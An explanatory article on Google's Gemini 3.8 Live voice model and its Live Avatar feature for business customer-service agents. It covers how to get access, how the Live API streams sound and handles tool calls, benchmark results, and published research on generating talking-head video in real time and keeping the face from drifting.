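# Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar: Google's talking video agents for businesses

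## What did Google launch, and who can use it?

Live Avatar is a Google feature that gives a talking AI system a computer-generated face. A customer opens a video window on a company's website and speaks to the figure on the screen, which answers aloud with lip movements and expressions that match its words. The speech comes from Gemini 3.8 Live, Google's model for spoken conversation. Google sells the two together to businesses, mainly for customer service.

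Gemini 3.8 Live is a Google model that companies can use to build spoken agents, and Live Avatar lets customers see those agents too. An agent is an AI system that can take actions through other software as well as answer questions. An airline's agent, for example, can move a passenger to a later flight. Most of the recorded phone menus and typed chatbots that companies used before could only give information, such as how to request that change.

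Two Google employees, Shuo-yiin Chang and CJ Zheng, announced the feature on 24 September 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a "near real-time visual presence" for Gemini's conversational AI. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google named two uses, customer service and interactive walkthroughs (guided tours of a product or a procedure). Launch coverage repeated Google's own praise for the feature's "precise lip-syncing, natural expressions, and fluid turn-taking", and the figure of 97 supported languages also comes from Google.

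McNeal's example of a task is a hotel check-in. Suppose a hotel builds an agent into its app. When a guest speaks, the app streams the sound to Google's servers through the Live API. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of commands that lets one program use another; the Live API carries sound, images and text to and from a Gemini Live model throughout the conversation. The model produces a spoken reply, Live Avatar produces matching video, and the app plays both. When the guest asks to check in, the model issues a tool call, a request to outside software, which here is the hotel's booking system. That call can run in the background while the guest talks about something else.

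Every step in this chain adds latency, the delay between an input and the response. A two-second pause hardly matters in a typed chat, but it can look like a fault on a face that has just been talking.

Google supplies the model and the face. The hotel has to supply the app, the agent's instructions and the connection to its booking system, which helps explain who can use Live Avatar.

### From a voice to a face

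In March 2026 Google released Live Avatar's direct predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which was built for spoken conversation and had no on-screen avatar. Developers could use it through Google's AI Studio, the Gemini API and a Gemini Enterprise product for customer service, according to Briefly's *The debut of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. The retailer Home Depot and the phone company Verizon, which tested it as Google's partners, strongly praised how well it mimicked human speech. It scored 36.1 percent on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, while audio models not designed for live conversation can score above 50 percent. Google also put an inaudible watermark, SynthID, into all the speech the model produced, as Abdullahi noted in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*.

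The 3.8 generation followed on 2 September, starting with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model. McNeal wrote on 24 September that Google had introduced Gemini 3.8 Live and a variant called Live Extended Thinking the week before. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.8 Live became generally available to business developers on 24 September, with improvements in voice quality, reliability and "agent orchestration". The entry does not quantify these improvements.

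The voice model reached business developers on the same day that Google announced the avatar, and some of the press treated the two as one product. The News International's *Google gives Gemini Live a face with new talking AI avatars* (2026) introduced Gemini 3.8 Live as an update that pairs a voice with an avatar, but a few lines later it more accurately described video generation laid over the model's speech. Gemini 3.8 Live is a separate product, and companies that want only a voice can use it without the avatar.

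Google had also offered avatars in other ways before September. In March, Google Cloud (2026) announced a partnership to bring interactive "digital humans" to large enterprises with Brahma AI, a company whose technology grew out of visual effects for films such as *Interstellar* and *Dune*. Planned uses included helping patients navigate public health systems. In April, Google Workspace's *Create and refine custom avatars in Google Vids* (2026) introduced a way for users of Google's video-making program to change its on-screen presenters' clothes or background to suit a brand or region. Vids presenters deliver a script in a finished video, while Brahma's digital humans can interact but depend on a partner's technology. With Live Avatar, Google offers both a conversational model and a face for it under its own name.

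### What "available in Gemini Enterprise" means

Gemini Enterprise is Google's brand for several business products. One is a subscription application for a company's own staff. Another is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where developers build and run agents. C# Corner's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes the platform as the evolution of Vertex AI, Google's earlier cloud service for machine learning, and mentions Agent Studio, a visual editor for people who want to write little code. Google keeps separate release notes for the application and the platform.

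Press accounts differ over which product a customer needs. McNeal wrote that Live Avatar was available only with a Gemini Enterprise subscription. Hale (2026), in *Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars*, referred to "Gemini Enterprise customers", which could mean customers of either product.

Businesses almost certainly get Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar through the Agent Platform rather than a subscription. Google's launch link leads to the platform's developer console, and the platform's release notes listed Gemini 3.8 Live on the day of the announcement without mentioning a subscription. Google normally charges for the platform by usage, so a company's bill depends on how much its agents process. Google bills even some features on the subscription side this way. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* for 20 October describe a gateway for programming tools whose traffic is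 billed through the Agent Platform. Charging by usage also suits the product, because the people who talk to a hotel's avatar are its guests, and a licence for each employee would be an odd way to charge for their conversations.

A business needs a Google Cloud account and someone who can build the application, so a small firm with one capable developer could start. Even a large firm that already pays for Gemini Enterprise seats would have to build an agent before its customers could talk to one.

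Live Avatar's release stage is unclear. The Agent Platform's notes list Gemini 3.8 Live as "generally available," Google's term for products it considers ready for production use, but don't mention Live Avatar. Live Avatar could be generally available too, or still in "preview," Google's term for earlier stages.

Access also depends on the type of avatar. Any customer of the platform can use a preset avatar from Google's library. Custom avatars, which start from a reference image the customer supplies, are limited to an allowlist of customers Google has approved. Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026) reproduces a passage from The Verge's launch coverage, which reported that organisations could choose an avatar from the library or create their own.

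This restriction weakens Google's sales pitch. According to MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026), Google wants to give companies "distinct visual identities to fit their brand". A face from a shared library does that poorly, because a competitor can pick the same one. A company that wants a unique face will probably need Google's approval.

### Products with similar names

Gemini Live, without a number, is the voice feature of Google's consumer Gemini app. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, announced in August that people could use it to manage an inbox hands-free and delegate other chores, and reported that 63 percent of users talk to Gemini out loud. The phone assistant did not gain an avatar, although several headlines about Live Avatar used the consumer name and could easily give readers that impression.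 McNeal states outright that Live Avatar won't be a consumer product, though consumers may well encounter it when they contact a company.

The mix-up also affects judgements of quality. Slashdot raised the question of how believable Live Avatar is, but relied largely on a writer at the blog Android Police who had talked with Gemini by voice alone. That writer found the replies fast, even after switching languages several times within a sentence, but never felt they were talking to another person. This is useful evidence about Google's conversational voice, but not about whether the avatar's face is convincing.

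The consumer app offers a different kind of avatar. Since June 2026, users have been able to make a video likeness of themselves with Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating video. They look into the camera, move their head and read numbers aloud, and can then type "@me" in a chat to appear in a generated clip. A reviewer for Android Authority found the resemblance so believable that it was unsettling. The likeness can also go into still images, according to Google's *Gemini Drops*. Live Avatar instead shows a figure that a business has chosen, which has to respond to whatever a stranger says.

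LiveAvatar, written as one word, belongs to HeyGen, a company that sells AI-generated video. It is the easiest of these products to mistake for Google's because both can use the same Gemini voices. Developers can connect LiveAvatar to Google's Live API by registering a Gemini key with the service. Gemini then handles the spoken exchange, and LiveAvatar renders the video. A company can therefore run an agent with a Gemini voice and a moving face without using Google's Live Avatar, so it is worth checking whose video a "Gemini live avatar" demonstration shows.

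### Since the launch

Google has released many models since September, but none seems to replace Gemini 3.8 Live. Between 13 October and 18 November, it added four Gemini 4 models to the Agent Platform, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, along with versions for cybersecurity. Google promotes them for coding, analysis and long tasks that an agent carries out through other software. Google Cloud had listed no Gemini 4 Live model by 23 November, so Live Avatar probably still runs on the model it launched with.

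Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) and a lighter version generally available on 26 October. Since 13 November, developers have been able to try a tool that changes the age, pitch or accent of a voice from a written description. The TTS models read existing text aloud and are a separate line from the Live models, which hold conversations.

Wider access to custom avatars would be the most important change for businesses, and Google recently made a similar change for another product. On 17 November it removed the allowlist for AlphaGenome, a genetics model, so any Google Cloud project can now deploy it without requesting access. The platform's notes list no such change for custom avatars, but that is only weak evidence that the restriction remains, because the notes don't mention Live Avatar by name.

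It also appears that no company has said publicly that it uses Live Avatar with its customers, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Live launched with Home Depot and Verizon as named customers. Most coverage of Live Avatar dates from 24 and 25 September. Some companies may be using it without saying so, since a business can test a customer-service agent for months before it has reason to announce one.

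## How does Gemini keep talking while it looks things up?

Gemini 3.8 Live can keep talking during a lookup because the business's application runs the lookup in the background. How quickly an avatar answers and how well it handles interruptions depend on how that application and Google's servers exchange messages.

### One conversation, step by step

A conversation begins when the company's application opens a WebSocket, an internet connection that stays open and lets both sides send data at any time. An ordinary web request ends after one reply, so it would work poorly for speech, where people talk over each other. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* advises against connecting customers' devices directly to Google. In the hotel example, the guest's phone would connect to the hotel's server, which would log in to Google and pass the sound along.

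The first message sets up the session by naming the model, giving the agent its instructions (such as the hotel's check-out rules) and listing the tools it may use. The hotel can add information later, but it can't rewrite the instructions or add a tool during the session, so the first message has to cover everything the agent might need to do.

Sound then flows in both directions. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies 16-bit audio, at 16 kHz from the customer and 24 kHz from the model. A rate of 16 kHz means 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, enough to capture frequencies up to 8 kHz. Traditional phone lines cut off at about 3.4 kHz, which makes "s" and "f" easy to confuse. An app can therefore give the model a clearer signal than a phone call would. The audio is uncompressed, and the customer's side uses 256 kilobits per second, which an ordinary mobile connection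 can handle.

If the customer turns on a camera, the application can also send images, at most one per second. That is enough for still objects, so the agent can read a booking reference on a piece of paper or recognise the model of a broken router. It can easily miss a nod or a quick gesture, and it can misjudge repeated movement or flashing. A warning light that flashes exactly twice a second would be at the same point in its cycle in every image, so it would look permanently on or off. Google Cloud gives play-by-play coverage of high-speed sports as an example of an unsuitable use. The limit doesn't apply to the avatar's video, which is a separate stream.

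Google's servers monitor the incoming sound for the start and end of speech, which is called voice activity detection. The end is harder to judge, because a guest who pauses may have finished or may be looking for a booking number. Developers can set how long a silence must last before it counts as the end of a turn. A one-second setting lets a guest hesitate briefly without losing the turn, but it also delays every reply by about a second. The servers process speech as it arrives, so the model doesn't have to start from nothing when the turn ends.

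*Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation, describes a hybrid mode, available since August, in which Google's servers detect when speech starts and the application reports when it ends. An app with a push-to-talk button, for example, can report the end as soon as the guest releases the button.

A microphone in a hotel lobby will also pick up remarks meant for other people. Developers can turn on a setting that lets the model stay silent when speech isn't relevant to it. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* says the models can tell speech addressed to them from background chatter, but it gives no error rate.

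The reply arrives in short pieces, which Google's servers send as fast as the model generates them. The application stores the pieces and plays them at normal speed. If the guest starts talking, the servers cancel the rest of the reply and notify the application, which has to stop playback and delete the stored pieces. If the developer forgets to include the deletion, the agent will keep talking over the guest.

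After an interruption, the session's history can also include words the guest never heard, because it keeps everything the servers had already sent, and some of that may still have been waiting to play. If the guest cuts in just before the agent mentions a deposit, the history could include the sentence about the deposit, and the agent might not repeat it. Developers can turn interruptions off for announcements that a customer has to hear in full.

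### One model instead of three

Gemini 3.8 Live is a native audio model, meaning a single model takes in and produces speech. In many older voice agents, one program transcribes what the customer said, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

Each program in the chain adds some delay. With illustrative times of 0.3 seconds for transcription after the customer stops speaking, 0.5 for the text model and 0.2 for the synthesiser, the customer would wait one second. Engineers can shorten the wait by starting each program before the previous one has finished, so a well-built chain can also be fast. A native model avoids the handovers but still needs time to reason, which for hard questions can take longer than everything else combined.

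The difference is clearer with tone of voice. A transcript loses almost everything but the words, so "that's just great" reads the same whether the customer is pleased or furious. A native model receives the sound itself. An optional feature called affective dialog lets Gemini adapt its response style to the customer's expression and tone, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. An agent could slow down for someone who sounds confused, for example, though laws on emotion detection may affect where a company can use the feature. Google doesn't seem to have published how often the model judges a customer's mood correctly.

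In a chain, a transcription mistake also carries through to every later step. If the first program writes "the 30th" when the guest said "the 13th", the text model has no recording to check. A native model can use the sound and the context together, but it can also get words wrong. Its mistakes are harder to trace because the reply didn't depend on a written transcript. Developers can request transcripts of both sides of the conversation, but these may not match how the model interpreted the audio. A bank that needs to explain exactly why an agent moved a customer's money might therefore prefer the older chain.

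Google DeepMind says its live models handle phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses reliably. A hotel would still be wise to have the agent read a booking number back to the guest, because one wrong digit could bring up another person's reservation.

### Checking in a guest

Gemini 3.8 Live makes asynchronous tool calls by default, so it can keep talking while it waits for outside software to return a result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google released in March, could only make tool calls that paused the conversation until the result came back. Developers can still choose that kind of call for Gemini 3.8 Live, which makes sense when the agent shouldn't continue without the result, as with an identity check.

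Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* described background calls for the business platform before Gemini 3.8 Live. In its example, a customer asks for the time in New York while the agent books a flight.

The timeline below shows how the hotel check-in McNeal described could work. All the times are assumptions, including the eight seconds that the booking system takes.

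| Assumed time | What the guest experiences | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The guest finishes asking to check in. | Google's servers start to measure the silence. |
| 0.5 seconds | The guest waits. | The servers treat the turn as finished, and the model prepares its response. |
| 1 second | The avatar says it is finding the reservation. | The model issues a tool call, and the hotel's application passes it to the booking system. |
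| 4 seconds | The guest asks when breakfast starts. | The booking system is still working. |
| 6.5 seconds | The avatar begins to explain the breakfast hours. | The model answers from the hotel's instructions, without a tool call. |
| 9 seconds | The avatar is still talking about breakfast. | The booking system returns a room number, and the application sends it to the model. |
| 10 seconds | The avatar tells the guest which room is ready. | The model uses the result of the call. |

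If the call paused the conversation, the guest would ask about breakfast at four seconds and hear nothing until at least nine seconds. An asynchronous call doesn't speed up the booking system, so the check-in takes just as long either way, but the guest can use the wait to ask other questions.

The hotel's developers also have to make sure their application keeps handling other messages while it waits for the booking system. Otherwise, the connection freezes. Google Cloud recommends handing slow requests to a separate background process and waiting only for quick ones, such as a weather lookup.

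The agent also needs to tell the guest that something is happening. In Google Cloud's flight example, the application prompts the model to say that it is booking the ticket. The newer models can produce such phrases without being prompted. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) gives "let me check that" as an example. These phrases can also prevent duplicate requests, because a guest who hears nothing may say "hello?" and the model may respond by sending the same request again. Google Cloud says the chance of this is small, and suggests that the application ignore a second request while the first is pending.

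Once the result is ready, the application can tell the model when to mention it. In the timeline above, the hotel chose to wait for a pause, so the avatar finished explaining breakfast first. The application could instead add the room number silently, and the avatar would mention it only if the guest asked. It could also have the avatar announce the result immediately, but in Google Cloud's example of this, the model never answers the customer's question about the time, so this option is best for urgent news.

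### Interrupting a pending request

Google's documentation is least clear about what happens in the conversation if the guest changes their mind while the booking system is still working.

Google's guide, which covers Gemini 3.8 Live, warns that the server discards pending tool calls when the customer interrupts the model. Google Cloud, however, describes tool calls as completely independent of conversation turns. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that speaking cancels a tool call only if it interrupts the model. In the timeline, the guest asks about breakfast after the avatar has stopped talking, so the check-in continues. If the guest spoke over the avatar at two seconds, even just to say "thanks", the server might cancel the check-in.

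Google may also have written the rule about discarded calls before background calls existed, and never updated it. Developers can't tell from the documentation, so they would need to test what happens when someone talks over the agent during a slow request.

The server tells the application which calls it has cancelled, but by then the hotel's booking system may already have assigned a room or charged a card. Google Cloud's API reference says only that the application may try to undo such effects. If the hotel doesn't undo them, the guest could have a room that the agent has no record of, and could be charged again if they repeat the request.

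Hotels can largely avoid this with a standard technique from online payments. The application gives each check-in its own reference number, and the booking system processes each number only once. The application should also look up the reservation's current state after a cancellation and pass it to the model, so the agent can accurately tell the guest whether the check-in went through.

### Reasoning and speed

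The model still has to decide which tool to call and what to do with the answer, and better decisions usually take longer. The best measurements of this trade-off come from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which let developers choose how much it reasoned before speaking. On the highest setting, it scored 95.9 percent on the Big Bench Audio test and took 2.98 seconds to respond, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. On the lowest, it responded in 0.96 seconds but scored 70.5 percent, with about seven times as many wrong answers.

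The lowest setting was also the default, so developers who didn't change it got the faster version rather than the higher-scoring one. The model's score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, also fell from 36.1 percent to 26.8 percent on the lowest setting, according to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026).

Google describes Big Bench Audio in that document as a test of skills such as recognising sounds and captioning audio. Artificial Analysis, which ran it, treats it as a test of reasoning about spoken questions. The scores fit the second description better, because extra time to think should help much more with a logic puzzle than with recognising a dog's bark.

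Google tried to soften the trade-off with two new models, announced on 15 September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Live alternates between reasoning and speaking, and developers can't adjust how much it reasons. Extended Thinking reasons in the background while it talks, and fills the time with short remarks about its progress. A customer may hear the first words quickly and still wait for the answer. Before ending a call, an application has to check whether Extended Thinking is still working, because the model can finish a sentence long before it finishes the task.

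Google doesn't appear to have published response times for either model, so it is hard to tell how much of the trade-off remains. Wheatley reported these test results from the launch:

| Test | What it measures | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to Speech Quality Index | Overall quality, combined into one score | Extended Thinking | 82.6, the highest so far |
| Big Bench Audio | Reasoning about spoken questions | Extended Thinking | 97.7 percent |
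| T-Voice | Completing customer-service tasks for a simulated caller | Extended Thinking | 68.6 percent |
| T-Voice-banking | The same, with banking tasks | Extended Thinking | 35.1 percent |
| EVA-Bench | Task success and conversation quality in simulated calls | Gemini 3.8 Live | First place |
| Speech Agent Arena | Head-to-head comparisons of voice agents | Gemini 3.8 Live | Second place |

Extended Thinking beat OpenAI's GPT-Live-1-Astra and xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 on the quality index. The first-place result on EVA-Bench is harder to interpret because the ranking depends on how much weight accuracy and the caller's experience each get. ServiceNow, the business-software company that runs the test, scores the two separately.

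The T-Voice results matter most to a business because the tasks most closely resemble a customer-service agent's work. The results are also much weaker than the Big Bench Audio score. Extended Thinking failed nearly a third of the general tasks and nearly two-thirds of the banking tasks. A model can evidently answer almost any spoken puzzle correctly and still fail to complete a customer's request, which may require several tool calls in the right order and close attention to the company's rules.

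Even these scores may overstate how well Live Avatar performs. Google Cloud's overview lists the avatar as a feature of Gemini 3.8 Live and doesn't include Extended Thinking among the models available through the business version of the Live API. Companies that use Live Avatar probably get the model that reasons less, which would probably score lower on T-Voice. A hotel could reasonably let such an agent handle check-ins if staff can step in when it fails, but a bank should be much more careful.

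### Do the older limits still apply?

Google Cloud's API reference gives two limits that would matter a lot for an avatar. Sessions last ten minutes by default, and the model is worse at using tools when input and output are spoken. The reference applies these limits to the "Gemini Live API and Gemini 2.0", and its code examples use Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google Cloud's overview, which covers Gemini 3.8 Live, doesn't mention the limit on tool use or discuss session length at all.

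The problem with tools is probably less severe now than the warning suggests. On ComplexFuncBench, which tests sequences of travel-booking requests that depend on one another, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8 percent with spoken prompts, while an earlier Gemini 2.5 model scored 71.5 percent. Google ran this test itself with synthetic speech generated from written prompts, so the model may not have faced the noise and hesitation of real calls. Some weakness may remain, given the low T-Voice scores. The best check would be to give Gemini 3.8 Live the same tasks in writing and in speech, but Google doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

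The ten-minute default may well still apply, so developers should plan for it. Ten minutes is long enough for most hotel check-ins but not for a difficult insurance claim. The server warns the application before it closes a connection, and the application can reconnect from a saved checkpoint and continue the same conversation. Very long conversations can also exceed the new models' separate input limit of 128,000 tokens (the small units into which a model divides text and sound). An optional feature compresses the conversation so far to make it fit.

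Reconnecting is least reliable while a tool call is running. Google Cloud warns that a session may not be resumable at that point, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint loses some data. If the connection closed during a check-in, the guest might have to repeat the request, and the hotel's application would again have to avoid booking the room twice.

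## How is a talking face generated in near real time?

Google has published Live Avatar's settings but very little about how it makes the video. Several research groups have described systems that do the same job, including one from Alibaba that is also called Live Avatar. Google's method may differ, but any such system has to turn speech into video at least as fast as the video plays.

### What Google documents

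A developer sets the agent's face, instructions and tools in the message that opens a session. According to Google's developer reference page *Class LiveClientSetup*, these settings apply for the whole session, so a hotel probably can't change its virtual receptionist's face during a conversation.

Developers have only a few settings to choose. Google's *AvatarConfig* lists the name of a preset avatar, a reference image for a custom one, and separate bitrates for the compressed sound and video. A bitrate is the amount of data per second, and a higher one generally gives a cleaner picture but needs a faster connection. Google's *CustomizedAvatar* lists only an image and its file type as what the developer supplies for a custom avatar, so if the person's mouth is closed in the image, the system has to generate the teeth without a reference.

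The video arrives as MP4, a format that stores compressed pictures and sound along with their playback times. A voice-only agent sends uncompressed audio, but an avatar's speech most likely travels inside the video, which makes it easier for the app to keep the lips and voice in sync. This probably explains why the avatar has its own sound setting.

Google Cloud doesn't state the video's resolution, frame rate or delay, and developers can't set them. Google also doesn't appear to have disclosed the video model's design, size, hardware requirements or any lip-sync score. The model may or may not be related to Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating video.

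The programmers' reference mentions an "avatar model", and McNeal described the product as a combination of real-time video generation and speech models. These hints fit a design in which Gemini 3.8 Live produces the voice and a second model animates a face to match. The published systems below mostly work that way, but Google's system may differ in any of the details.

### From a still picture to video

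One way to animate a face is to predict how the head, eyes and lips should move, then reshape the reference picture to match. Ditto, which works this way, has only 0.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It preserves the face very well because it edits an existing picture, but its lip-sync scores are low.

The alternative is to generate every frame from scratch, which usually takes a much larger model. *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the system Alibaba built with several universities, does this with 14 billion parameters.

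It first compresses the reference picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The latent stays in memory throughout the conversation as a record of the person's appearance.

Another program, a speech encoder, converts the sound into numbers. The encoder wav2vec 2.0, for example, produces one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of speech, or two per frame at 25 frames a second. The video model can learn from these numbers that a "p" goes with closed lips. The rest of the face is harder to animate, because head movements and expressions are only weakly related to the sound of the voice (Quignon, Chopin and colleagues, 2025, *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*). Someone could say the same sentence with a nod, a raised eyebrow or neither, so the model has to produce something plausible.

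The frames come from diffusion, a method that starts with random noise and removes it in steps. During training, the model receives latents of real video mixed with noise:

noisy latent = (1 − s) × clean latent + s × noise

Here s runs from 0, which is clean video, to 1, which is pure noise. The model learns to predict the noise minus the clean latent. To generate new video, the system starts from pure noise, subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference, and repeats. With four equal steps, it subtracts a quarter each time. It needs several steps because a prediction from pure noise resembles a blend of many possible faces, which the later steps sharpen. If the predictions were perfect, one step would be enough. A decoder then turns the finished latents into frames.

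Most video diffusion models process a whole clip at once, so each frame can depend on frames that come later. That doesn't work in a live conversation, because the later speech doesn't exist yet. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) criticizes an earlier two-person system for needing the entire conversation before it could generate anything.

Streaming systems instead generate video in short chunks, each of which depends only on the current speech and earlier chunks. Alibaba's chunks contain three latents, which is probably 12 frames, since video models of this type usually pack four frames into a latent. Frames within a chunk can still influence one another in both directions, which helps with lip-sync because people often start shaping their lips before they make the sound. The system also keeps the previous four chunks in memory, about two seconds of video, so that a movement such as a head turn continues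 from one chunk to the next.

Developers can make a streaming model by retraining one that processes whole clips. For *Vorch-Streamer* (2026), researchers used an existing model to generate 80,000 clips of talking people, each 12 to 21 seconds long. They trained a copy of the model to process such clips block by block. They then trained it to continue from its own output, using the original model as the standard to match, because a live system always builds on its own imperfect frames.

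### Making 25 frames a second

At 25 frames a second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds and a 12-frame chunk lasts 480. The system has to finish chunks in less than 480 milliseconds on average, or the video will eventually freeze. If every chunk took 500 milliseconds, the system would fall 20 milliseconds further behind each time and use up a 200-millisecond reserve in ten chunks, or about five seconds.

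Large diffusion models miss this target by a wide margin. Huang and colleagues measured how much each of their changes helped:

| Version of the system | H100 chips | Frames per second | Wait for the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, 80 passes through the model | 1 | 0.29 | 45.5 seconds |
| Distilled model, 5 passes | 1 | 3.66 | 4.56 seconds |
| Four denoising steps, each on its own chip | 4 | 10.16 | 4.73 seconds |
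| The same, with a fifth chip for decoding | 5 | 20.88 | 2.89 seconds |
| The same, with faster low-level code | 5 | 45.2 | 1.21 seconds |

The biggest speedup came from distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the results of a slower "teacher" model in far fewer steps. This made the system about 13 times faster, but it still ran far below 25 frames a second.

The next change divides the denoising steps among several chips, like an assembly line. One chip performs the first step on a chunk, passes the result to the next chip, and immediately starts on the following chunk. The frame rate therefore depends on how long a single step takes, while the wait for the first frame depends on all the steps. In the finished system, going from two steps to four left the frame rate at 45.2 and improved the lip-sync score from 6.41 to 7.03, but raised the wait from 0.68 to 1.21 seconds.

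These results are for video of 720 by 400 pixels, which is fine for a small window but well short of high definition.

A system can generate more than 25 frames a second and still respond slowly. Suppose the speech model takes 100 milliseconds to produce the first half-second of speech, and the video model takes 300 milliseconds to animate it. Compression takes another 50, the network takes 80, and the app delays playback by 200 in case later chunks arrive late. The avatar would start to speak 730 milliseconds after the speech model began its reply, because the app has to delay the audio as well to keep it in sync with the lips. The system also needs time beforehand to detect that the customer has finished speaking and decide what to say.

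Huang and colleagues use "real-time" to mean only that the system generates video faster than it plays. They estimate a total delay of about three seconds, including network transport, and concede that this is too slow for seamless conversation. Google's "near real-time" could refer to generation speed, delay or both. A company trying Live Avatar can measure the delay by timing from the end of a question to the first movement of the lips.

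The Alibaba system would also be very expensive to offer to customers. It needs five H100s, high-end Nvidia data-centre chips, which together generate 45.2 frames a second, not quite enough to serve two customers at once.

Other systems need less hardware. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the technology arm of the Chinese retailer JD, reached 16 frames a second on a single chip. At that rate a 12-frame chunk takes 750 milliseconds, so the system could only keep up with video played at 16 frames a second, which looks choppier than a film at 24.

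*Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) reports real-time generation on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, at 33 times the speed of its teacher model. The model generates the voice and the picture together, which should help them match but would make it an awkward fit for a company that already has a voice model.

Predicting motion separately probably still takes the least computing power. In *AVTR-1* (2026), the motion generator has only 153 million parameters, about a ninetieth of the Alibaba model's size, and the system can run in real time on consumer graphics cards. The generator predicts five frames at a time, or 200 milliseconds of movement at 25 frames a second. Short chunks let an avatar change what it is doing sooner when a customer interrupts.

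### The face while the customer speaks

An avatar stays on the screen while it listens, whereas a voice agent can just be silent. If the avatar freezes, the customer may think the connection has failed. The system therefore has to show some kind of video throughout the conversation, even if the customer does most of the talking.

The simplest option is a loop of the avatar blinking and breathing. It takes little computing power, but the avatar can't react to anything the customer says.

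*AVTR-1* uses two streams of sound. The avatar's own speech drives its mouth and head while it talks, and the customer's speech drives its movements while it listens. The same model handles both, so the avatar can go from speaking to listening without a jump between two separate videos. *AVTR-1* also distinguishes two delays that customers notice: how soon a reply becomes audible, and how long the avatar keeps talking after an interruption. The second is harder to shorten with a face, because a mouth that snaps shut halfway through a word looks wrong. An app can cut off sound instantly, but the system needs a few frames to bring the lips to rest.

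It is hard to predict from sound alone how a listener should move. Someone who hears "my flight was cancelled" might nod, frown or stay still, and all three would be natural. A model that learns to predict the average of these reactions can produce a face that barely moves. To address this, *REALM* (2026) first predicts a rough path for the listener's movements from the speaker's voice and the listener's recent motion, then adds variation in expression.

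Some systems also use a camera. *EvolvingAvatar* (2026) uses video of the user's face as well as both voices, and keeps adjusting its model during the conversation. *Avatar Forcing* also responds to non-verbal signals, so an avatar could return a user's smile.

Google promises "fluid turn-taking" but doesn't appear to have documented how Live Avatar behaves while it listens. The avatar could react to the customer's voice in the ways described above. Returning a smile would be much harder, because the Live API accepts at most one image a second from the customer's camera. The avatar might miss the smile or react a second late.

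Researchers often check whether a generated face moves enough by comparing it with recordings of real people. *DyStream* (2025), for example, measures six aspects of head position and 52 of facial expression in every frame, then calculates how much they vary over the video. This can reveal a stiff avatar, but not one that nods at the wrong moment.

### Why the face drifts

Since each chunk builds on earlier ones, small faults can carry over. A slightly smudged eyebrow becomes part of the input for the next chunk, which may smudge it further. Five minutes of video at 25 frames a second takes 625 chunks of 12 frames, enough for a barely visible fault to grow until the face looks like a different person's. Quignon and colleagues saw this happen with OmniAvatar, an earlier system whose faces gradually lost their likeness and turned orange in longer videos.

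Huang and colleagues compared several systems on clips of about ten seconds and on videos of more than five minutes. To measure likeness, they used an image model, DINOv2, to compare each generated frame with the reference picture. A score of 1 means the two match as closely as the measure can detect. The table also gives a common lip-sync score, for which higher is supposed to be better.

| System | Likeness, short clips | Likeness, long videos | Lip-sync, short clips | Lip-sync, long videos |
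|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Live Avatar | 0.96 | 0.97 | 7.03 | 7.16 |
| Ditto | 0.99 | 0.97 | 4.09 | 3.98 |
| Hallo3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 4.74 | 6.18 |
| WanS2V | 0.95 | 0.80 | 5.89 | 6.04 |
| OmniAvatar | 0.95 | 0.66 | 6.77 | 8.00 |

Huang and colleagues built their model on WanS2V, so the difference between those two rows comes largely from their methods for reducing drift.

The most effective one is to add noise to the system's memory of earlier chunks. The noise hides fine detail, including faults, but leaves broad movements intact. The model can still continue a head turn, but it has to take the details of the face from the stored reference, which doesn't deteriorate. Without this change, likeness in long videos fell from 0.97 to 0.81. *JoyStreamer-Flash* also adds noise to previous frames, and uses extra denoising steps for the first ones because everything later depends on them.

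Drift can also start with the reference picture. A real photograph differs slightly from the images a model produces, and over hundreds of chunks this mismatch can push the colours steadily in one direction. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the photograph with the model's own first generated latent. Without the replacement, the video slowly turned grey. However, any error in that first latent could stay for the whole conversation, which would matter most for a custom avatar of a real employee.

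The third cause is how these models track time. Each frame has a position in the sequence, and so does the reference picture. As the video goes on, the gap between the current frame's position and the reference's grows far beyond anything in the training clips, and the reference has less influence. The fix is to keep moving the reference's position forward so that the gap stays the same. Without it, likeness fell to 0.86, and the hair and facial features visibly changed.

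With all three remedies, the system ran for more than 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) after training on clips of about three seconds. *InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports consistent faces over arbitrarily long videos. Gemini sessions last ten minutes by default, so drift is probably solvable for Live Avatar. However, the Alibaba remedies assume a fairly still scene, so they should suit a receptionist behind a desk much better than a guide who walks through a building.

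### What the scores miss

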